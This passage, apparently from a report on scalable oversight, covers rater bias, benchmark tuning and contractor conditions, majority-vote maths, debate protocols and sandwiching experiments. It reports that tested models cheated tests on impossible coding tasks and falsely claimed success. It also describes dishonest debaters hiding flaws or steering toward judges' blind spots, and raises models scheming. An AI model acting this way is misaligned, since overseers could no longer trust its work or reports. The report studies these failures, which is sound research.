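Arena's operators then said that Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the experimental model "to optimize for human preference". They changed their policies and, according to Willison (2025), released more than 2,000 Arena contests for public review. The contests contain long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). The downloadable version ranked well behind the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when Arena scored it, according to AINews' *Meta’s Maverick AI Falls Short in LM Arena Benchmark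 Rankings*.

Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled its entry as experimental. But Meta had not said that the score did not apply to the model it was giving away.

The episode suggests that Arena's visitors reward length, formatting and a friendly tone. But the two versions may also have differed in other ways, so style may not explain the whole drop in rank. A fair test would present the same facts in both styles.

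### Citations that do not support the claim

Search Arena applies the same voting method to models that search the web and cite what they find. In *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues describe more than 24,000 conversations and about 12,000 votes. They found that people tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims.

This is a problem because a citation is supposed to make an answer easier to check. A voter has to open and read the source to find out whether it supports the sentence, and a visitor to a free website has little reason to do so. The journalists who audited news answers for the EBU did check, and poor sourcing was one of the most common faults they found. If a developer trains a model on votes from people who notice citations but don't check them, the model can get a higher reward by adding links than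 by finding better ones.

The votes alone do not prove that the extra citations caused the preference. Answers with more citations may also be longer or contain more information, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured.

### Time limits and unfamiliar subjects

Developers can instead pay people to check answers carefully, but contractors have often said that they lack the time or knowledge to do so. Alba (2023), a Bloomberg reporter, spoke to six contractors and saw internal documents for *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, an article about raters for Bard, the chatbot that preceded Gemini. Some tasks had deadlines as short as three minutes, and contractors without specialist training judged answers about subjects such as medication doses and state laws. Some earned as little as $14 an hour.

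In its guidelines, Google asked raters to watch for misleading content but told them to rely on their "current knowledge or quick web search". They did not need to do a rigorous fact check when rating helpfulness. In one example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, and Google treated the error as minor. That is reasonable for judging whether the answer is useful overall, but a model trained on such ratings would be penalized very little for getting a date wrong.

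Google replied that some of the workers may have been rating tone or presentation instead of accuracy. It said that ratings do not directly affect its models' output and that it has other ways of improving accuracy. It also denied one worker's claim that an automated system flagged workers for being slow.

In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on a TechCrunch report, described new instructions for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company. Previously, they could skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise in a subject such as coding or mathematics. Under the new instructions, they had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful content that required a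 special consent form.

One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to improve accuracy "by giving it to someone better". Google answered that raters also give useful feedback on style and format, that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, and that in aggregate they help it measure how well its systems work. A layperson can judge whether a medical answer is clearly laid out, but someone could later take a good mark for layout as a sign that the dose is correct. Google can avoid this if it keeps the rater's note with the rating and leaves the rating out of any measure of accuracy, but it did not say in its statement whether it does.

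A 2025 survey suggests that such conditions affected more than a few unhappy individuals. The Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The workers' employers included GlobalLogic, Telus and Scale AI. Of the 69% who had target times for their tasks, more than half felt the targets were often too short for accurate work. A contractor who checked facts for Google projects described having five minutes per task and feeling "like a factory worker for knowledge".

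Pay rules can make a time target much stricter than it looks. A Telus worker said that if a video took 10 minutes to review and the target was five, the company would pay for five. A former worker for the platform Outlier described tasks that expired after an hour and paid nothing to anyone who had not finished. People paid this way lose money when they take time to look up a doubtful claim. In the tests with known answers, raters who had only about three minutes missed many errors even when they earned more for being right.

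According to the survey's summary, 87% of workers were regularly given tasks for which they had inadequate training. In the detailed answers, 20% said this happened several times a day, 26% said several times a week, and 37% said "sometimes", meaning at least once a month. The 87% seems to include everyone who did not answer "never", so a fairer summary would be that nearly half faced the problem several times a week or more.

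The organisers recruited people through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted those with complaints. A union also has an interest in publicising poor conditions. The respondents included search raters and content moderators as well as people who rate language models. The survey therefore shows that many workers report these problems, but not what share of all raters have them.

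Conditions also differ between employers. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a Canadian journalist describes six months at xAI, much of it spent tracing how the chatbot Grok had reached its answers and correcting it when it made up facts. She used her journalistic skills, mainly on politics, crime and news, and earned more than she had in journalism. This is one person's account, as many of the complaints are, but it shows that an AI company can hire raters who know how to check claims and assign them that work.

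### Contractors who let AI do the rating

A rater who is short of time or knowledge can ask a chatbot for the answer. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reports that companies dismissed contractors working on OpenAI's models for doing this. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects and obtained internal documents, one of which indicates that some projects involve more than 10,000 people. All three contractors said that reviewers must not use AI, and two said that people had lost their jobs for using it. One admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

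Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. Mercor said its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them.

One contractor told Cox that people use AI "all the time", but nobody has published a count. Dismissals would not show how common the practice is, because they include only the people the companies catch. The instructions forbid reviewers to use AI detection software, on the grounds that it is unreliable, so reviewers look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI, and work finished very quickly. These signs are most useful for written comments. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, waits a few minutes and clicks on its choice leaves much less evidence. Reviewers may also suspect an honest contractor whose style resembles AI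 writing.

An older estimate comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in which Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West of EPFL, a Swiss university, asked crowd workers to summarise medical research abstracts. They used keystroke records and a program trained to recognise AI text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. That figure applies to one writing task soon after ChatGPT appeared. A chatbot saves more effort on a summary than on a choice between two answers, so the rate among raters may have been lower. Chatbots have since become much better and more familiar, which would raise the rate.

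Using AI does not necessarily make a rating worse, since a good model may judge a difficult answer better than a hurried person. But the developer believes it has collected independent human judgements. Suppose three raters each independently make mistakes on 30% of items. Their majority vote is wrong on about 22%. If two of them copy their verdicts from the same chatbot, which is also wrong on 30%, the majority always matches the chatbot and the error rate returns to 30%. The raters also appear to agree more often, so a developer who uses agreement to check quality will think the data has improved.

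Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and sometimes chose answers at random, or deliberately chose the worst one to sabotage the training. This does limited damage if few people do it. If 70% of honest raters prefer an answer and one rater in ten votes at random, its share of the vote falls to 68%. If those random voters instead always vote against their real preference, it falls to 66%. The better answer still wins in a large sample, but a single saboteur can easily change the result on a panel of three.

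## Theory of feedback on tasks that people cannot check

When raters copy their judgments from the same chatbot, they lose the independence that makes a majority vote useful. The majority can also be wrong when a task is too hard for the raters, even if each of them works honestly and alone.

### Majority votes on misleading items

Suppose five raters independently judge whether an answer is correct, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right when at least three of them are, and the chance of that is

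10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 0.84

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three raters are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are right. The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, extends this to any number of voters. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

The theorem also implies that adding raters makes the majority less accurate when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. Some items, such as a fluent argument with one subtly false step, mislead most people. If each rater is right about such an item only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

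Developers rarely know which items are misleading. If a fifth of the items are misleading and the rest are ordinary, each rater will be right 64% of the time overall. A very large panel would be right about the ordinary items and wrong about the misleading ones, so its accuracy would level off at 80%, even though developers who saw only the 64% average would expect it to approach 100%. For this reason, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats random noise and systematic error as separate problems.

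Raters' errors are often partly shared. If the errors of every two raters have a correlation of c, the average of n verdicts is as noisy as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent verdicts. With a correlation of 0.44, nine raters are worth two independent ones, and no number of raters is worth more than 2.3. Panels of language models have this problem too, according to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Even with access to the gold labels, established ways of combining the models' votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panels' accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges would have reached.

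### How training selects the errors that raters miss

Misleading items do more damage once a developer trains on the verdicts. Suppose a model's answers are 50% right, 40% plainly wrong and 10% misleadingly wrong. A panel of five with the accuracies above votes on each answer and approves 84% of the right answers, 16% of the plainly wrong ones and 68% of the misleading ones. The developer then trains the model to write each kind of answer as often as it appeared among the approved answers, and repeats the process. This is much simpler than RLHF, but it also rewards answers that people approve.

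| Kind of answer | Before training | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 76% | 90% |
| Plainly wrong | 40% | 12% | 0.5% |
| Misleadingly wrong | 10% | 12% | 10% |

The feedback has made the model much more accurate. But training has removed the errors that raters could see and left the others, so misleading answers now make up 95% of the errors, up from 20%, and the false approval rate has risen from 27% to 66%. This happened even though no rater became worse at judging, and it doesn't require the model to intend to deceive anyone.

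The result is worse if raters approve misleading answers *more* often than right ones. Each round then increases the ratio of misleading answers to right ones, until almost no right answers are left. This may not be rare, since crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment found the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, which probably had the most.

### Checking and producing

Most proposals for scalable oversight assume that checking work is easier than producing it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assumed this about many of the tasks people want AI to do. The assumption holds for a school timetable. Finding one in which no pupil has two lessons at once can take a lot of searching, but anyone can check a finished timetable by reading through it.

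The premise is weaker for claims that something does not exist. One input that crashes a program proves that it has a bug, but no single observation proves that it has none. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a related example in which a model writes code and human judges cannot tell from reading it whether or how it will run.

Human feedback can also fail because the rater's list of things to check is incomplete. A rater can easily confirm that a meal plan meets a calorie target without knowing that the grapefruit in it interacts with the user's cholesterol medicine. Noticing a missing criterion can take more knowledge than satisfying the listed ones.

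Some parts of a piece of work can be easy to check while others are not. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) and a November Yam News report on the Millennium Prize problems covered the result.

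Mathematicians had tried for decades to prove that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists, and when OpenAI produced a proof, a computer could check it. A proof-checking program confirms that every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. It cannot confirm that the definitions match what physicists mean by the theory, so people had to judge what the proof established. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. Douglas, Gross and colleagues also reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on. A missing citation does not invalidate any step of a proof, so only people who knew the field could find that fault.

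### Splitting a task into parts

People who cannot judge a whole task may still be able to judge its parts. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to train a model on this principle.

A person receives a question that is slightly too hard and breaks it into easier subquestions. Copies of the current model answer these, and the person combines the answers. The developer trains the model to give the combined answer without the intermediate steps. The improved model can then answer harder subquestions, so the person can take on a harder question in the next round. Nobody has to judge a hard answer as a whole. In the paper's experiments, a simple program stood in for the person, and the tasks were small algorithmic problems such as finding the shortest path through a network.

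The method requires that the task can be split into parts and that errors do not accumulate. Both conditions are easier to meet in such problems than in ordinary writing. A person who checks each paragraph of a biography for false dates can still miss that the whole book describes the women in it only as wives. Even rare errors can accumulate. If an answer needs 100 parts to be right and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole answer is right only 37% of the time.

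Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, splits up the judging instead. Developers first use ordinary human feedback to train assistants for tasks that people can evaluate. People then use these assistants to evaluate a harder task, and the developers train the next model on those judgements. That model can then help people evaluate even harder tasks.

Leike and colleagues give the example of a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every training judgement would take far too long, so one assistant summarises the plot for the person judging it, another checks the grammar and another describes how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel. But the assistants' faults also affect the person's judgement. If the raters who trained the character assistant overlooked a stereotype, its descriptions may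 leave the stereotype out, and the person judging the novel will be less likely to notice it than someone who reads the whole book.

### What debate could achieve in theory

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the judge does not have to find them unaided.

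*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. One AI writes the code, and another claims that one of its functions returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second objects to one step, a call to a library of existing code, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

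Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to work out which questions a judge could settle with advisers' help. Their judge has limited time but makes no mistakes. Alone, it can settle only questions it can work out quickly. If one adviser proposes an answer, the judge can also settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions can be checked quickly, such as finding a workable timetable. The forum post *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* explains that adding an opponent lets the judge handle claims that some solution survives *every* rebuttal, and that each further exchange allows another layer of solution and rebuttal.

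With enough exchanges, debate can solve any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. One example is whether the first player in a board game can force a win. With 30 choices at each of 40 moves, the game can go about 10⁵⁹ ways, too many to examine. But if two perfect players each play to win, the judge needs to watch only one game. The proof assumes perfect players because a win against an opponent who makes mistakes does not show that the winner could have forced it.

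The judge does not even have to read the whole debate, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate is efficient with your time*. One debater writes down the result of every step in a long computation. The other points to a step that does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation is a circuit of s simple operations, the number of yes-or-no values the judge must read is at most

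log₂(s) + 3

For about a million operations, the judge reads 23 values, of which 20 identify the disputed step and three give its inputs and output. For a billion operations, the judge reads 33. The paper proves that a judge can settle every problem within the reach of efficient debates by reading a number of values that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length.

This would save a great deal of expensive human time, but the result assumes that the debaters are all-powerful and that each value it counts is simply right or wrong. People can record with one click whether a reply is condescending, but they may still disagree about it after an hour's thought. Since the verdict depends on a single check, an error in that check decides the whole debate.

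### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Barnes pointed out that a dishonest debater can exploit the limits on what real AIs can compute. The debater splits an easy question into parts so difficult that neither side can find the false one. Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it had already appeared in practical trials of debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this problem with prime numbers. Suppose a large number is the product of two secret primes. A fast test can show that it is not prime without revealing its factors, and no known efficient method can find them. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters can tell that one of these claims is false, but not which one. If there are 1,000 ranges and the honest debater challenges one at random, it will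 probably pick a true claim and lose.

The judge cannot reject an argument merely because the opponent says it contains a flaw somewhere. A dishonest opponent could say that about any long argument, including a sound one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into parts. The second debater, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. The prover then picks a part and says whether its estimated probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part until it reaches a question for a person to answer. The prover is rewarded in proportion to the error it has exposed.

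Suppose the prover has hidden one false claim among ten, and neither it nor the estimator can locate it. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, where the estimate is off by only 0.1, so the prover earns little. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average over many questions, an honest estimator can compete with a dishonest prover using computing effort comparable to the prover's. But their bound on that effort includes a factor of 2³ᵠ for a claim with q parts. With ten parts the factor is about a billion, so the prover must keep the number of parts small.

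An honest prover is only sure to win if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose a claim rests on whether most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, a single faulty one overturns it, and ρ is 50. A chain of reasoning in which every step must hold is also unstable, with ρ equal to the number of steps. The protocol may therefore reject a correct argument that has no stable form. This is safer than accepting a false one, but it limits what debate can be used for.

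The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and are now co-authors.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the earlier protocol. The second debater can either win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors or pick one part of it to examine. If the first debater falsely says that two-thirds of the studies support its claim, it must have misrepresented at least a quarter of the studies it cites. Checking ten of the cited studies at random would expose at least one misrepresented study with a probability of about 94%. If the first debater says that 50 of 99 studies support its claim, the second debater would have to check all 50, so the rules let it object that the argument is too sensitive instead.

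If each of the parts must be split again, the chance of reaching a false claim falls by a factor of ρ at each level. With three levels and a ρ of 4, that chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 repeated debates would catch a lie 95% of the time. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 parts. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it uses people only as a source of answers. Their guarantee applies to each question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate is an average over many questions.

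### Errors that the judges share

The proofs for these protocols assume that the person's answer at the end of a debate is correct. If a person wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest debater would have an 85% chance of at least one wrong ruling against them over 190 repeated debates. Asking several people about each final claim would remove most of the random mistakes, but not the ones people share.

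*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists *good human input* as one of the conditions for debate to reward the right behaviour. This condition is hard to meet because debaters choose which questions reach the judge. Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that they can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. Researchers call this judge hacking.

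Suppose judges are wrong about 1% of the questions that could end a debate, and these errors are scattered at random. If a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 100 questions, there is a 63% chance that the judges are wrong about at least one of them. An average accuracy of 99% therefore gives little assurance that a dishonest debater will lose. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voudouris, Witte and Akata regard the worst question a debater can reach as the crucial test.

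Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. Juries help when jurors make different mistakes, but combining votes can amplify a bias that jurors share, as it did for the five raters who were each right 40% of the time. A dishonest debater would look for questions on which jurors share a bias. Developers would therefore have to recruit jurors with different biases, which is harder than recruiting more jurors.

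Debate also addresses only some of the weaknesses of human judgement. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list five: biased judgement that varies with context, contested values, limited attention, limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and limited expertise. Debate mainly helps with limited attention and expertise. Two debaters might narrow a dispute over whether a job reference is biased to the word "supportive", but the judges could still disagree about whether the word is demeaning.

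### When the parts are vague too

In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI extended this concern to every method that splits up a task. Their paper, *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, discusses plans to have AI systems do the research that would show whether the next, more capable system is safe. It focuses on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

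One such task is estimating the probability that a new model is *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Developers could split it into smaller questions, such as how relevant an experiment on a different model is to the new one. But that question also requires judgement, experts may disagree about it, and a wrong answer could invalidate the whole assessment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a task helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. They say nobody knows how far this is true of the research they have in mind.

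The same difficulty arises with social bias. A developer can split the question "Is this model unfair to women?" into two questions. The first is whether the model's answers change when a woman's name replaces a man's, which a program can test. The second is whether the change is justified, which may be as contested as the original question.

Even correct answers to the parts can produce a wrong conclusion if their uncertainties are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming. Suppose the chance of scheming was 50% at first, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption, and there is a 20% chance that it is false and the papers are worthless. The chance of scheming is then

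0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

or about 10%, a hundred times higher, although nobody has made an error in any single paper. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine evidence of this kind. AI systems may make the problem worse than it is among human researchers, because copies of one model share the same training and are likely to share its mistakes.

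They also expect models trained on human approval to keep making the kinds of research errors that reviewers tend to miss. Many errors are still easy to catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. The testers knew that any claim of success was false because they had made the tasks impossible, but reviewers of real research do not have that advantage.

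The paper makes an argument and reports no experiment, and its conclusion depends partly on how quickly people discover mistakes. For much of the 19th century, physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually recovers from bad judgement in this way, but argue that developers cannot safely wait to find out that they have misjudged a dangerous model. With an ordinary chatbot, users will soon discover a wrong answer about a bus timetable when they miss the bus, but a slight bias in how it ranks job applicants could go unnoticed for years.

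Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing whether oversight methods work on vague tasks by using questions that experts can judge reliably but non-experts cannot. Researchers could then give the non-experts different kinds of help and compare their verdicts with the experts'.

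## Experiments in which AI assists or replaces the rater

Researchers have run tests of this kind since 2022, mostly on questions with definite answers. They call the design sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts supply the gold labels at the end. The non-experts are like raters whose task is too hard for them, but the researchers can find out afterwards where the non-experts went wrong.

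### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues ran the first such experiment and simplified it in two ways. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The model was a chat assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF.

Five contractors worked on each of two tasks. One task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of tests in school, university and professional subjects. The other used questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short for reading the story. Participants answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it.

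| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant scored about 10 points higher than the model's best score on both tasks, and improved on their own unaided scores by more than that. Some asked the assistant whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation each time so that earlier replies would not influence the next. For the stories, they asked the assistant for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

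The assistant also made people too confident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The researchers also combined the participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence. This vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but it was right on only 81% of those 84.

The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group who had scored 84% or 89% without help, because someone who outperforms the model does not fit the design. They acknowledge that this made it harder to see cases where the assistant fails to help. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, so people could learn which tactics worked. But accuracy rose by only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work, so this learning probably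 explains little of the gain.

### Whether people were checking the answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations from this experiment. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer if they did not.

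The scores fit this explanation closely. Suppose people know 43% of the answers and guess the rest from four options. Without help, they score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 0.57

If they accept the model's answer whenever they would have guessed, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, they score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

These scores almost exactly match those that Bowman and colleagues measured, even though the calculation assumes that people catch none of the model's errors. The match may be partly luck, since the calculation also assumes that the model does equally well on questions people can and cannot answer. People may also have sent more messages simply because a question was hard.

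If the explanation is right, people improved the exam results by supplying knowledge the model lacked. Once the model has all the knowledge they have, they can no longer help in this way and can only defer to it.

The explanation does not fit the stories, because people could not already know the answers to questions about a story they had not read. For the stories, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy. The story result is therefore better evidence that people can get reliable information from an unreliable model, at least when they have a text to check its answers against.

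### Online research that confirmed wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about difficult two-option questions. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who used it were right 69% of the time. Others, who also read arguments the model had written for both options, were right 73% of the time, which was not reliably different from the model's score.

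For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 106 British freelancers and gave each 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered surgery, contract law, the law of evidence, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave their initial view, read GPT-4's answer, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

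The guided group answered 73% of the questions correctly and the other group 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Always accepting GPT-4's answer would have scored 75%. In a secondary analysis that allowed for differences between participants and questions, the guided group's confidence in the right answers rose slightly less than the other group's.

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research even when it was wrong, although the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many took finding no contrary evidence as support for the answer. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs.

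The guidance was also poor. Experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong and judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Better lists might have helped more, but a model that misinterprets a question may also suggest the wrong things to check.

Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to simple methods, questions with two options and judges without expertise. They say little can be concluded from their results about the promise of scalable oversight in general, and that the bias may be weaker with better methods or when answers are easier to check. They recommend that researchers compare any new method with a baseline of simply showing people the model's own answer. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which an oversight method had beaten that baseline.

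### AI-written critiques

A critique gives the rater something more specific to check than an overall answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, OpenAI asked people to look for faults in summaries that covered one aspect of a longer text. Some of them also saw eight model-written critiques. A critique might point out that a summary describes a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the story takes place in a video game.

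People who saw the critiques reported about 50% more faults. They found something to criticise in 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without help, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The unaided ratings had therefore made the model look better than it did when people read more thoroughly.

People might have accepted false critiques because they sounded plausible. To test this, OpenAI had some people write summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other people found the flaw 27% of the time without AI critiques and 45% of the time with them. The summaries' writers judged about the same share of all reported flaws to be valid in both cases (73% without critiques and 71% with them), so the extra flaws were mostly real. Even with critiques, people missed more than half of the deliberate flaws.

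A critic can help a rater only with the flaws it describes. OpenAI found that its models could often detect that an answer was flawed without being able to explain the flaw, and the gap between detecting and explaining flaws did not clearly narrow in larger models.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise answers. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then compared critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used their judgements to train CriticGPT with RLHF. Because the contractors knew about the bugs, they could tell whether a critique had found them.

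CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones in 63% of cases. An earlier rater had already caught these errors, so the 63% does not measure how well CriticGPT finds natural errors that people miss.

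CriticGPT also reported nonexistent and trivial problems much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more bugs but contained more false claims. These can harm training because a rater who believes a false claim will mark down a correct program.

When people edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited critiques were much more thorough than those people wrote alone, and contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. But people and CriticGPT together caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, so people contributed mainly by removing false claims.

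McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found that the critique had identified a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the gap is because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, but a developer using a critic to decide which ratings to check again would also look only at flagged answers.

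McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on ratings people made with CriticGPT's help, so they could not show that better error detection produces a better model. They warn that critic models may remove some human biases but introduce new ones. The programs in the study were also short, and bugs spread over many files may be harder to pinpoint.

Later researchers have paid more attention to whether the person adds anything. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better when people were more accurate than the AI on their own, and worse when the AI was more accurate. Critiques can still help people with tasks that don't involve computer code, as they helped the native speakers in *JuICE*.

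### Dividing the work between people and AI

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind looked for cases where people still had the advantage over AI. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict served as the gold label.

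The researchers built an AI rater from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, explained what the quotations implied for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the majority verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. If the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 usable runs, for example, the confidence was 61%.

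The AI rater was right on 87.7% of all sentences. The researchers recruited the human raters online without selecting for fact-checking skill, and individually these raters were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of several people raised accuracy, to 80.6% according to the paper's main text or 84.7% according to its appendix, but both figures are below the AI's.

But the AI did badly when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where it was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's verdicts for the other 1,638, on which it was right about 92.4% of the time. The combined accuracy was

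(1,638 × 0.924 + 280 × 0.713) / 1,918 ≈ 0.893

or 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. People corrected only about 30 more sentences than they spoiled, but they had to judge only 15% of the total. The researchers chose the cut-off of 62% using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so it may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

This method works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. It cannot catch errors that the AI makes confidently, because no person reviews those sentences.

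### Evidence, verdicts and over-reliance

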